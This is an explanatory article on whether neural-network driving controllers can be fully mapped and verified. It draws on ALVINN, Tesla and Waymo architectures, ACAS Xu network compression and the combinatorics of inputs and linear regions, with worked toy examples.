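# Interrogability of learned vehicle control systems: whether a neural network's driving behaviour can be fully mapped, and whether testing can make up for what is not known

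## How a neural network drives a car

A neural network is a mathematical formula containing many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Carmakers and robotaxi companies now use neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. A vehicle controller whose behaviour comes from training on data is called a learned control system. Older controllers followed rules that engineers wrote, but a learned system has no written rules to look up. Its interrogability is how far people can get reliable answers about what it will do on inputs it has never run on.

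### A formula with learned numbers

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds the products and a constant. In a ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") network, the unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

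A toy braking controller is enough to show the arithmetic. It has two inputs, the distance *d* to an obstacle in metres and the car's speed *v* in metres per second, and two ReLU units, A and B:

A = ReLU(2*v* − *d*)

B = ReLU(*v* − *d* + 5)

braking = 0.02 × A + 0.03 × B

A braking value of 0 means no braking, and 1 or more means full braking. Unit A comes on when the obstacle is less than two seconds' travel away, and unit B when it is closer than one second's travel plus five metres. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the obstacle is 30 metres ahead. Unit A gives 40 − 30 = 10. Unit B's sum is 20 − 30 + 5 = −5, so it gives zero. Braking comes to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, a fifth of full force. Other inputs switch the units differently:

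| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Unit A | Unit B | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 |

The four rows cover every combination of on and off. Within each combination, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. With both units on, for instance, braking equals 0.07*v* − 0.05*d* + 0.15. So a patient reader can work out everything this controller will ever do. It contains nine numbers, counting two constants that are zero. A network that drives a real car does the same kind of arithmetic with millions of weights or more, and the number of on-off combinations rises steeply as units are added.

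### Training, and why nobody writes the rule

The toy network's weights make sense to a human reader because a human picked them. Training instead sets weights through many small corrections. Suppose a human driver braked at 0.3 with the obstacle 30 metres ahead, and the network's output was 0.2. Unit A stood at 10, so raising its weight in the last line from 0.02 to 0.021 raises the output to 0.21, slightly closer to the driver's. Unit B was off and contributed nothing, so its weight in that line stays the same. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates a small correction of this kind for every weight in every layer, and the training program applies the corrections and moves on to the next example. After many thousands of examples, each weight is a compromise among all of them, and no single weight holds an instruction such as "slow down for cyclists". Scientific American's *Can We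 Open the Black Box of AI?* explained in 2016 that a network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections at once, whereas a conventional database would keep it at a definite address.

An early and well-documented case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network whose input was a video image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These fed five units in a middle layer, which fed 30 output units ranging from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove a converted van for about five minutes while the program adjusted the network's weights to match the person's steering. Later versions had only four middle units and, according to Waibel's lecture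 slides *ALVINN*, a total of 3,994 weights.

Pomerleau described what a programmer would otherwise have had to do for each type of road: decide which features of the image matter, write a detector for each, and write a procedure to calculate a steering angle from the detected features. Training replaced all of that work. As a result, no person decided which features matter, and that decision was encoded somewhere in the weights.

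Developers today give much the same reason for wanting learned controllers. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the AI team at Tesla, argued in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that driving is full of small value judgments, and that writing them out one by one is hopeless. He gave the example of a deep puddle on a two-lane road. A programmer could write one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane, but the right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the road is visible.

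### Separate modules or a single network

Self-driving cars have traditionally divided the work of driving among separate modules. A perception module finds vehicles, people and lane lines in the sensor data. A prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and pedal commands. Some of these modules may contain neural networks, but they pass each other data that an engineer can read, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds.

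In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that this design gives each module a clear objective and makes failures relatively easy to interpret. But they add that the lists discard information from the original sensor data, and that a perception module can score well on its own test while getting wrong the things the planner most needs. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), of the London company Wayve, give the example of a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, whom a system with a fixed set of categories may misread.

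An end-to-end system does away with the hand-made interfaces. A single trained network turns sensor readings into a driving command or a planned path. Tesla's end-to-end network takes in camera video, navigation instructions, sound and the car's own motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy roughly illustrated the scale with seven five-megapixel cameras and 30 seconds of history, which he said was not the exact configuration. That comes to about two billion tokens, or small pieces of input data, from which the network has to produce two correct numbers. By June 2026 Tesla was running driverless taxis on this software in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and had sent 1.3 million vehicles a version that needs a supervising driver.

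Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, rejects pure end-to-end systems, in which a model goes directly from raw pixels to steering commands. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company objected that people have a hard time understanding how such a model reaches its decisions. Waymo therefore adds a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios placed Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi on the other side of the dispute, and noted that the standards Waymo recommends favour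 Waymo.

Waymo's and Tesla's designs are more similar than the debate about them suggests. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training corrections pass through its whole model, from the driving output back to the sensors. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concluded from this that Waymo also trains its fleet's model end to end. The model would also fit Guan and colleagues' definition of end-to-end, which covers any system in which engineers optimise the learned parts together for the final driving output, whether or not it produces readable results along the way.

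Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs. In an earlier talk under the same title, Elluswamy described "probes" that make the network output the positions of surrounding vehicles, or a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, so that engineers can trace a mistake. The probes can be detached when the car is driving. Waymo's system produces its readable outputs (objects, lanes, road layout) on the road too, where they support the validation layer that can overrule the main model. The two systems therefore differ, but by less than calling one a black box and the other not would suggest. Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, so people may have questions about that layer as well.

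### The closed loop and the operational design domain

A driving network works in a closed loop, in which each command moves the car and so changes the next image the network receives. An error therefore affects later inputs, unlike a mistake by a program that labels photographs. ALVINN handled about 15 images a second at up to 55 miles per hour, so at top speed the van travelled about 1.6 metres between images. At that speed, a heading error of one degree moves a vehicle sideways by more than 40 centimetres every second. The camera is soon recording the road from an angle that was rare in training, so the network's next command is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues describe how errors compound in this way until the car leaves its route or hits something.

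A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane and so provides no examples of getting back to it. To create such examples, Pomerleau used a computer to shift and rotate each camera image, as if the van had been elsewhere on the road, and to calculate the steering that would bring it back. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* compared three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path, all of which had processed the same number of images. The first had trained only on the raw images, the last of which came from a long right-hand bend, and it soon drove off the right side of the path. The second had also trained on shifted images, and it stayed on the path but ran on average 29 centimetres to the right of centre. The third used shifted images too, but also kept training on a store of earlier images, which reduced the average error to under 3 centimetres.

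A network's score on recorded images is therefore weak evidence of how the car will drive. Waymo compares testing on recordings to stepping into a video replay, in which the other traffic moves but does not react to the car.

Developers also limit a system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. A robotaxi company may confine its cars to certain cities. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla promises driving "almost anywhere", provided the owner supervises. ALVINN's domains were much smaller, and Pomerleau trained one network for single-lane roads and another for two-lane roads. People define these domains in words like "highway" and "daylight", but the network receives only numbers from its sensors, so two scenes that fit the same description can differ in the pixels on which the steering depends.

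### ALVINN at the bridge

Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991 with a Humvee. As on other trips, he trained the system for a few minutes and then let it steer. It seemed to work until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and he grabbed the wheel to avoid a crash. According to Scientific American, only after extensive tests of the network's responses to different images did he find that it had been relying on the grass at the roadside, which stopped at the bridge.

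In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau measured the same kind of fault on a multi-lane highway. Throughout the short training stretch, a patch of grass on the median filled the upper left corner of the image. The patch grew larger the further left the van was, so its size was an excellent guide to how far right to steer. Training gave those corner pixels large weights, and the network made little use of the middle of the image. Pomerleau then tested the network on 180 recorded images, 32 of which showed a guardrail in place of the grass. The average steering error on those 32 was more than double that for the full set, and he concluded that the van would have left the road and crashed.

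Adding random speckle to training images is a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details, but it made Pomerleau's networks steer worse, especially past guardrails. The speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact.

ALVINN networks also learned false cues other than grass. On a dirt road with a ditch on its right, another network drove well in one direction but lurched from side to side in the other, because it had come to depend on the ditch. In a further case, the cue was a smear that the image-shifting software had left at the edge of the picture. The length of the smear matched the correct steering during training, but there was no smear on the real road. Elluswamy warned of the same danger in 2026, saying that a network might learn to brake because tree branches are shaking.

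Pomerleau's thesis nonetheless lists among its central claims that neural networks "are not just black boxes". It prints ALVINN's weights as a set of small pictures in which the heavily weighted corners are easy to see. The pictures fit on one page because the network has only four middle units. Karl Iagnemma, founder of the driverless-taxi startup nuTonomy, was less hopeful about the larger networks that followed. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, he called the output of an end-to-end system "a fairly inscrutable function". Even ALVINN's reliance on grass was discovered only after the car swerved at the bridge. It is harder to find such a reliance before it causes a failure, in a network far too large to print, when nobody knows what to look for.

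## What it means to be able to question a control system fully

Before the Humvee reached the bridge, Pomerleau could have run any image through ALVINN's network and seen how it would steer. But he needed to know whether anything on the road ahead would make the network steer badly, which was harder to find out.

Interrogability has no settled definition. Here it means how far people can get reliable answers about inputs a system has not run on, and it covers both kinds of question and any practicable means of answering them. The closest established concept is the "agent interrogation task". *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) sets this task for a computer program. The program connects an unfamiliar robot to a simulator and gives the robot a plan, such as loading a truck, driving to a depot and unloading. It then records how many steps the robot completes and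 the final state. Each result rules out a family of candidate descriptions of the robot, until a single set of readable rules remains. Checking the candidates one at a time would be impractical, since even two actions and five yes-or-no facts allow more than 100 million of them.

The method is certain to find the right rules if rules of this simple form can describe the robot. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) also specifies that the setting must be unchanging, fully observable and deterministic, and a street with parked vans and other drivers meets none of these conditions.

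At most, interrogation could produce a full map, which is a correct statement of a system's output for every possible input, in a form that people or computers can search for dangerous cases. The toy braking controller's map consists of four linear formulas and the conditions under which each applies. It can be used to check whether the controller ever leaves the brakes off when an obstacle is less than five metres away. Unit B's sum is *v* − *d* + 5, which is positive whenever *d* is below 5 and the car is not reversing. This one line of algebra shows that the controller brakes at least a little in all these cases, even though there are infinitely many of them.

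Even a full map of a controller does not show what happens to the car. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, and the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The toy controller starts to brake 40 metres away, but so gently that the car hits the obstacle at more than 35 km/h. To discover this, an engineer needs the map, the physics of the car, and a specification that states exactly what must hold and for which inputs.

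### Transparency, interpretability, explainability and determinism

Several related terms are more widely used than "interrogability", but not consistently. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions for them. Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, complain that people use "interpretable", "auditable" and "explainable" interchangeably, and propose distinguishing them by the question each one answers. Their question for auditability, whether the model behaves as expected, comes closest to interrogability. They reserve "explainability" for understanding every decision and every part of the model, whereas here it means only that someone can give a reason for one decision.

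Transparency, in Mittelstadt's usage, concerns how people design, test and govern a system. A carmaker could publish its training video, its test reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and still not know whether the car will stop for a ladder lying across the lane. Conversely, a supplier could keep the toy controller's history secret and hand over only its three lines of arithmetic, and the buyer could still work out everything it will output.

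Mittelstadt reports one definition under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. Suppose a lane-keeping controller were a table with 100 million entries, each giving a steering angle for one combination of position, heading and speed. It would be hard to interpret, because nobody could memorise it, but easy to interrogate, because a computer could quickly list every entry that steers left when the car is already over the left-hand line. By contrast, a commuter who has taken the same robotaxi route for a year may predict nearly every stop the car makes, yet have no idea what it will do when a carnival float blocks the road.

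To explain a car's driving to its passengers, the driverless-car company Motional and researchers at MIT have proposed a display that shows concepts such as "Close to Cyclist" as the car drives. If those words appear when the car brakes, the passenger has a reason for that braking, but no assurance that the car will brake for the next cyclist, who may be riding a cargo bike. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward points out that one project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot allow an accident at all and so has to predict what the model will do.

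Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. A network with fixed weights can be deterministic and still be very hard to question, because knowing its output for one photograph of a bridge is not enough to predict its output for another taken half a metre to the left. A car that picked at random between two equally clear lanes would not be deterministic, but a map could describe its behaviour completely by giving the probability of each choice.

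### Kinds of question

The effort needed for a reliable answer depends heavily on the question:

| Question | What it takes to answer | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| What does the car do on this input? | Running the network once | That input |
| On which inputs does it brake? | Using the weights to sort whole ranges of inputs | Every input in the range, often with some false alarms |
| Does it ever steer off the road in these conditions? | One bad run for a yes, a proof for a no | Every input that meets the conditions |
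| What would it have done if one thing had been different? | A second run, or a simulator if other traffic would react | That one alternative |

*SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) similarly separates evaluation queries, about outputs on given inputs, from verification queries, about inputs that perhaps nobody has tried. Its example of the latter is whether a speed controller would ever output more than 70 mph. White-box queries are about the network's internals, such as which units contribute almost nothing.

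A made-up controller with one input shows why the weights matter for such a query. Let *x* be the distance in metres for which the road ahead is visible, and let the target speed in miles per hour be

speed = 10 + 0.8 × ReLU(*x* − 20) − 0.8 × ReLU(*x* − 90)

The formula shows that the speed never exceeds 66. Its graph consists of straight pieces that can meet only at 20 and 90 metres, where a unit switches on. The speed is 10 up to 20 metres, climbs to 66 at 90 metres, and stays there. An engineer who tested the formula only at a thousand distances could not rule out a spike between two of them. Gerarts and colleagues wrote database queries that find these bends and slopes automatically for networks with one input and one middle layer. Driving networks have far more inputs and many layers.

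In principle, the weights contain the answers to a very wide range of such questions. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares a language for asking only about inputs and outputs with one that can also refer to the weights. It proves that, for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the second language can express every question of a standard type about inputs and outputs. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes such querying as the basis of verification, and as going far beyond running a model on a specific input. However, a question that can be expressed may still take too long for a computer to answer.

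Questions about what a system would have done in different circumstances are difficult in their own way. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes testing whether a person understands a model by asking them to predict how the output changes when one feature changes, which is easier than predicting the output itself. For a single image, an engineer can find the answer by changing the image and running the network again. For example, the engineer can lighten the pedestrian's coat and compare the two commands.

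On the road, changing one vehicle's behaviour also changes every later image. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) answers questions such as "What if vehicle 1 had stopped?" by sampling alternative futures from a traffic model and finding one in which the vehicle stopped. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a language model queries a driving simulator with such questions, for about five rounds on average, before explaining what the self-driving car did. DeepSeek-V3, which failed to use the what-if questions, gave the least correct explanations. All these answers depend on simulated drivers reacting as real ones would.

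### Asking a controller when it brakes

Fanoos (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) is a program that takes questions in something close to everyday language. It accepts three forms of question: "when do you ...?", "what do you do when ...?" and "what are the circumstances in which ...?". Each form also has a version with "usually", which the program answers by sampling. For questions without "usually", it has to consider all cases, which it does by working with boxes, or ranges of inputs, instead of single points.

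Suppose, for example, that the question is when the toy controller brakes, and one box contains all distances from 30 to 40 metres and all speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. Across this box, unit A's sum lies between −20 and 10, and unit B's is always negative. The car may therefore brake somewhere in the box, so the program keeps the box on the list and cuts it in two by speed. Between 10 and 15 metres per second, unit A's sum never rises above zero, so the car never brakes and the program removes that half. The other half stays on the list, and the program can cut it again.

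When the boxes are small enough, Fanoos searches a prepared vocabulary for phrases that fit them, such as "speed high". The user can ask for more or less detail. The answer should cover every state in which the controller brakes, though it may also include some in which it does not.

Bayani and Mitsch introduce the idea with a car. A passenger might ask "What do you do when you detect a person in front of you?", while an engineer might want the exact motor commands for a precisely specified scene. They tried the program on much smaller systems: a controller with seven inputs that balances a two-part pendulum on a cart, and a model with five inputs that predicts how busy a computer is. In more than 130 sessions with simulated users, the descriptions became more or less detailed as requested, but this doesn't show whether a human would have learned anything from them.

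These systems differ from a camera-driven car in their inputs as well as their size. The pendulum controller receives an angle and a speed, so an engineer can define "speed high" as a range of one number. A camera network receives pixels. To find out what it does when there is a person in front, an engineer would first have to define which combinations of pixel values show a person, and engineers have no exact definition. They could use a second network to recognise people, but then the answer would be only as reliable as that network.

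### Holding all the weights

A developer may have every weight of a neural network on file and still not understand how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that researchers can have a complete description of a trained network and can compute any aspect of it. Even so, they write that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how its processing truly works.

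A network's weights determine every answer about its outputs, but they do not make every answer obvious. In the same way, the number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, but writing it down does not reveal that they are 83 and 97. The weights directly give only the output for a given input. Answering other questions takes further computation, sometimes an impossible amount. Pomerleau had all of ALVINN's few thousand weights, but he did not foresee that the Humvee would swerve.

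Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, recovered the weights of trained networks that they could run but not inspect. They trained a group of candidate networks to match the outputs they had seen so far, searched for inputs on which the candidates' outputs differed most, ran the original network on those inputs, and repeated these steps. They recovered one network with over 1.5 million weights from 5.5 million queries, and another, seven layers deep, from 3.3 million. The largest error in any weight was about 0.0001.

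These results suggest that the number of questions needed to map a system can be far smaller than the number of its possible inputs. One of the smaller networks took images of 784 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, about 10<sup>1888</sup> such images are possible, but 550,000 queries were enough to recover the network's weights almost exactly.

The researchers knew the number of units in each layer and how they were connected, and they assumed that the network had been trained from random weights by standard methods. Without such assumptions, recovering a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even with them, recovery sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and networks with a narrow middle were especially difficult. The researchers could also recover a network only up to changes that don't affect its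 outputs, such as reordering the units. A very close copy may still differ from the original where two outputs are nearly tied.

Even if everything goes well, 5.5 million queries only give the questioner the network's weights, which the developer already had. The questioner still has to work out whether the car will ever steer off the road.

### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

Aviation provides a rare case in which engineers had a full map of a system's behaviour and replaced it with neural networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system's horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the lookup table behind this logic. The table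 holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states, or 600 million numbers. Engineers had already shrunk it by a factor of 180, but at more than two gigabytes it was still too big for the certified computers on existing aircraft.

The ACAS Xu table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. Julian and colleagues first trained a single network on all seven. It took up only 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower than the table. They then divided the table by the last two variables and trained a small network on each part. As *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains, nine time intervals and five previous advisories make 45 networks. Each takes the other five variables as inputs, and people often describe ACAS Xu as having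 five inputs. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of ReLU networks, describes the same array and says that it presents new certification challenges.

In simulation, the networks were eventually about as safe on average as the table. Over ten million simulated encounters, there were 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.85 with the first set of small networks. Two improvements to the training lowered the networks' rate to 1.45. They still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%. Julian and colleagues suggest that networks can do better than the table in some encounters because they vary smoothly between its grid points.

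The networks do not match the table exactly. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five of the 45 networks against the tables entry by entry. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. Clear states are far more numerous, so an overall accuracy figure hides most of the disagreement.

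The gap may be partly due to the choice of tables. The single network that Julian and colleagues trained reproduced 90% to 94% of the turning advisories. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used contain nearly 450 million states rather than 120 million, so they may be a different version from the one the networks learned to copy.

Replacing the table with a network also meant that a computer could no longer search row by row for a bad advisory. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulating millions of states could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and proposed formal proof as the next step.

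Engineers have since tried to recover what was lost in the compression. One approach, called a Safety Net, keeps the network but adds back the parts of the table where a proof tool cannot confirm that the network agrees with the table. According to Boniol and colleagues, this raises the storage for one table from 0.5 megabytes to at least 65. For a related system that gives vertical advisories, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the retained parts of the table take up most of the storage.

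Boniol and colleagues instead rewrote each table as a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input's digits that stores identical branches only once. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and reproduces every advisory exactly. An engineer can describe a forbidden combination of state and advisory, and a program will search the diagram and either show that there is none or produce an example. Some rules that researchers had earlier proved for certain networks turned out to be false for the tables. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby.

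A full map of hundreds of millions of cases can therefore fit into a few megabytes, if neighbouring cases mostly have the same answer and the inputs are a handful of numbers on a grid. Camera images have no such convenient grid. ACAS Xu also had a table of reference answers from the start, so Boniol and colleagues could count the networks' departures from it. Driving has only recordings of what particular drivers did in particular places, and no list of correct commands for all the other situations.

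### The argument from complexity

Legal scholars and regulators have to deal with the same gap. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of the European Union's approval rules for automated driving, starts from the view that nobody can fully inspect or verify these systems' real-world behaviour in a laboratory. He concludes that the rules never resolve the uncertainty before approval, and rely on continued adjustment of both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market. Others draw a stronger conclusion, that a system too complex to map is not safe to trust. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

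1. A driving network can meet too many situations for anyone to list them all with its response to each.
2. No shortcut, whether proof or explanation, covers all of those situations.
3. Tests sample too few of the situations to stand in for the rest.
4. Therefore nobody can show that the car is safe.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that showing a car to be safe requires accounting for the network's response to every situation. An engineer might reject this because the network's commands can be overruled by a simpler component that people can map. Someone who asks only that serious crashes be rarer than with human drivers might reject it too.

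## How the number of input and response patterns grows

The first premise, that a driving network can meet too many situations to list, follows partly from arithmetic. If a system has *n* inputs and each can take *k* values, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations. Each extra input multiplies the total by *k*.

### Counting the inputs

A controller with five inputs at 100 levels each has 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, possible input combinations. A computer that runs a small network a million times a second would test them all in under three hours. With ten such inputs there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and the same computer would need about three million years.

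Even a very small camera image gives a neural network thousands of inputs. A colour image 84 pixels wide and 28 pixels high contains 2,352 pixels with three colour values each, or 7,056 numbers in total. If each number has 256 levels, about 10<sup>16,992</sup> different images are possible. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

| Input | Numbers | Levels each | Combinations |
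|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller | 5 | 100 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Larger controller | 10 | 100 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Grey image of ALVINN's size | 960 | 256 | about 10<sup>2,312</sup> |
| Colour image, 84 by 28 pixels | 7,056 | 256 | about 10<sup>16,992</sup> |
| Two such images in a row | 14,112 | 256 | about 10<sup>33,985</sup> |

The last row matters because one image does not show how fast a cyclist is moving. Each further video frame multiplies the count by 10<sup>16,992</sup>.

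Elluswamy lists this growth, the "curse of dimensionality", among the main difficulties of Tesla's approach. In his example, seven cameras each take 36 images a second, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on his October 2025 talk. Over 30 seconds, they produce 7,560 images with about 38 billion pixels in total. Even if each pixel had only one of 256 values, the number of possible inputs would have about 91 billion digits.

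According to the same notes, Tesla's fleet can supply 500 years' worth of driving data every day. Collecting that much every day for a century, at 36 images a second, would yield about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> moments of driving, a negligible share of the possible inputs.

Engineers who test driving systems usually count scenarios instead of pixels. They describe each scenario by parameters such as the speed of the car in front, how hard it brakes and how slippery the road is. Ten parameters at ten levels each give ten billion scenarios. If a simulator takes one second for each, one machine would take about 317 years to run them all, and a thousand machines would take about four months. Twenty parameters would take ten billion times as long, so the thousand machines would need more than three billion years. Engineers often settle for covering combinations of a few parameters at a time.

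### Most possible images are noise

However, almost none of the 10<sup>16,992</sup> images could come from a camera on a road. If a computer picks all 7,056 values at random, the result looks like the static on an untuned television. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, because they show the same patch of tarmac or sky.

For a rough estimate of how much this removes, suppose each value had to fall within a band of 16 levels around the value next to it. Because 16 is the square root of 256, this rule would halve the exponent in the number of possible images. About one image in 10<sup>8,496</sup> would pass, leaving about 10<sup>8,496</sup> images, most of which would still not look like anything on a road.

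The objection is stronger when it starts from what can vary in the scene. On a straight, empty road in constant light, the image from a fixed camera depends almost entirely on how far the van is from the centre of the lane and which way it points. Mathematicians call the number of ways a set of images can vary its intrinsic dimension, which here is two, however many pixels each image contains. At 100 levels for each quantity, 10,000 images would cover the whole set. Pomerleau used this fact when he made new training images by shifting and rotating the ones he had.

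A city street varies in many more ways. Each additional road user takes four numbers to describe, two for position and one each for direction and speed. So twenty road users add 80 numbers, and if each number can take only ten values, there are 10<sup>80</sup> arrangements, not counting differences in weather, clothing or the shape of the junction. Many of these arrangements are impossible, such as those with two vans in the same place, and many others differ in ways that don't matter to the driver. The intrinsic dimension of street scenes may therefore be far lower than the number of pixels but still too high to list every scene.

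Nobody has a complete list of the quantities, either. An engineer who tested ALVINN at every lane position and heading on a grassy road would have covered all the variation that seemed relevant but missed the bridge, because no one had thought of the grass as a parameter. A camera can also produce images unlike any ordinary scene, for example when mud covers half the lens.

The objection shows that 10<sup>16,992</sup> is a poor estimate of the number of situations a car can meet. However, the premise requires only that there be too many situations to list, and a few dozen independent quantities are enough to make that true.

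### Smooth outputs and grids

Another objection is that nobody needs to try every input if similar inputs give similar outputs. An engineer could test the points of a grid and infer what happens between them.

This works well for the toy braking controller introduced earlier. With its weights, braking changes by at most 0.05 for each metre of distance and 0.07 for each metre per second of speed. Testing every combination of whole-number distances from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second takes 101 × 41 = 4,141 runs. Each of the infinitely many other inputs in this range is within half a metre and half a metre per second of a tested one, so its braking value differs from the tested value by at most 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06.

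But the number of grid points, like the original count, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the grid's spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 with two inputs, by about a million with 20, and by about 10<sup>2,124</sup> with 7,056. Even the coarsest grid for the small colour image, with only a dark and a bright setting for each value, has about 10<sup>2,124</sup> points.

The grid spacing also has to suit the steepest change anywhere in the network's output, which can be very steep. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives as one reason for seeking formal guarantees that small changes can have significant effects. Each unit in the first layer may add up thousands of pixel values, so changes too small for a person to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change, which later layers can amplify. When two options are nearly tied,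 such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it, a slight change in the image may switch the network's choice. Smoothness for most inputs does not help, because the gap between two grid points may contain an exception.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compares sampling with an exact method on an ACAS Xu network. The exact method calculates the network's output at all of the infinitely many points on a line through its input space. It revealed patches where the network advised a strong turn in the middle of areas where it otherwise advised a weak one. A finite set of samples could have missed such patches.

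Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) also note in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that sampling at fixed steps can skip over small features if the steps are large, and takes too much computing if they are very small. Their program instead calculates how far it can move in a given direction before any unit in the network switches on or off, and jumps to that point. The output follows a straight line between one such point and the next, so the program doesn't miss any features by jumping.

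### Activation patterns and linear regions

Because of these switching points, we can also measure a network's complexity by counting its responses instead of its inputs. The activation pattern is the list of units that are on for a given input. As with the toy controller, each pattern reduces a ReLU network to a single linear formula, and a set of inputs that share the same formula is called a linear region. The toy controller has four patterns and four regions.

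With *N* units, each on or off, there can be at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. But most combinations can never occur. For example, if one unit is on only when a distance is below 10 metres and another only when it is above 20, the two are never on together.

For a network with a single layer of units, geometry gives the exact maximum number of on/off patterns. With two inputs, every possible input is a point on a sheet of paper, and each unit is on to one side of a straight line and off on the other. The first line cuts the sheet into two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both at different points passes through three regions and cuts each in two, making seven. Each region has one on/off pattern, so three units produce at most seven of their eight conceivable patterns,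 and at least one never occurs.

The general formula for *N* units and *d* inputs is

maximum number of regions = C(*N*, 0) + C(*N*, 1) + … + C(*N*, *d*)

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *N*. Three units and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Fifty units and five inputs, the size of the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, give 2,369,936. The number of on-off combinations of 50 units is about 10<sup>15</sup>, so geometry rules out nearly all of them.

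This saving depends on having few inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives the full 2<sup>*N*</sup> patterns. This may well be the case for a layer that receives camera images. A thousand units could then have about 10<sup>301</sup> patterns.

A network with many possible inputs can still be fully mapped if it has few units. A ReLU network of ALVINN's size, with 960 inputs and four middle units, has at most 16 activation patterns. Someone could write out a 960-coefficient formula for each pattern, and together the formulas would cover all 10<sup>2,312</sup> possible images.

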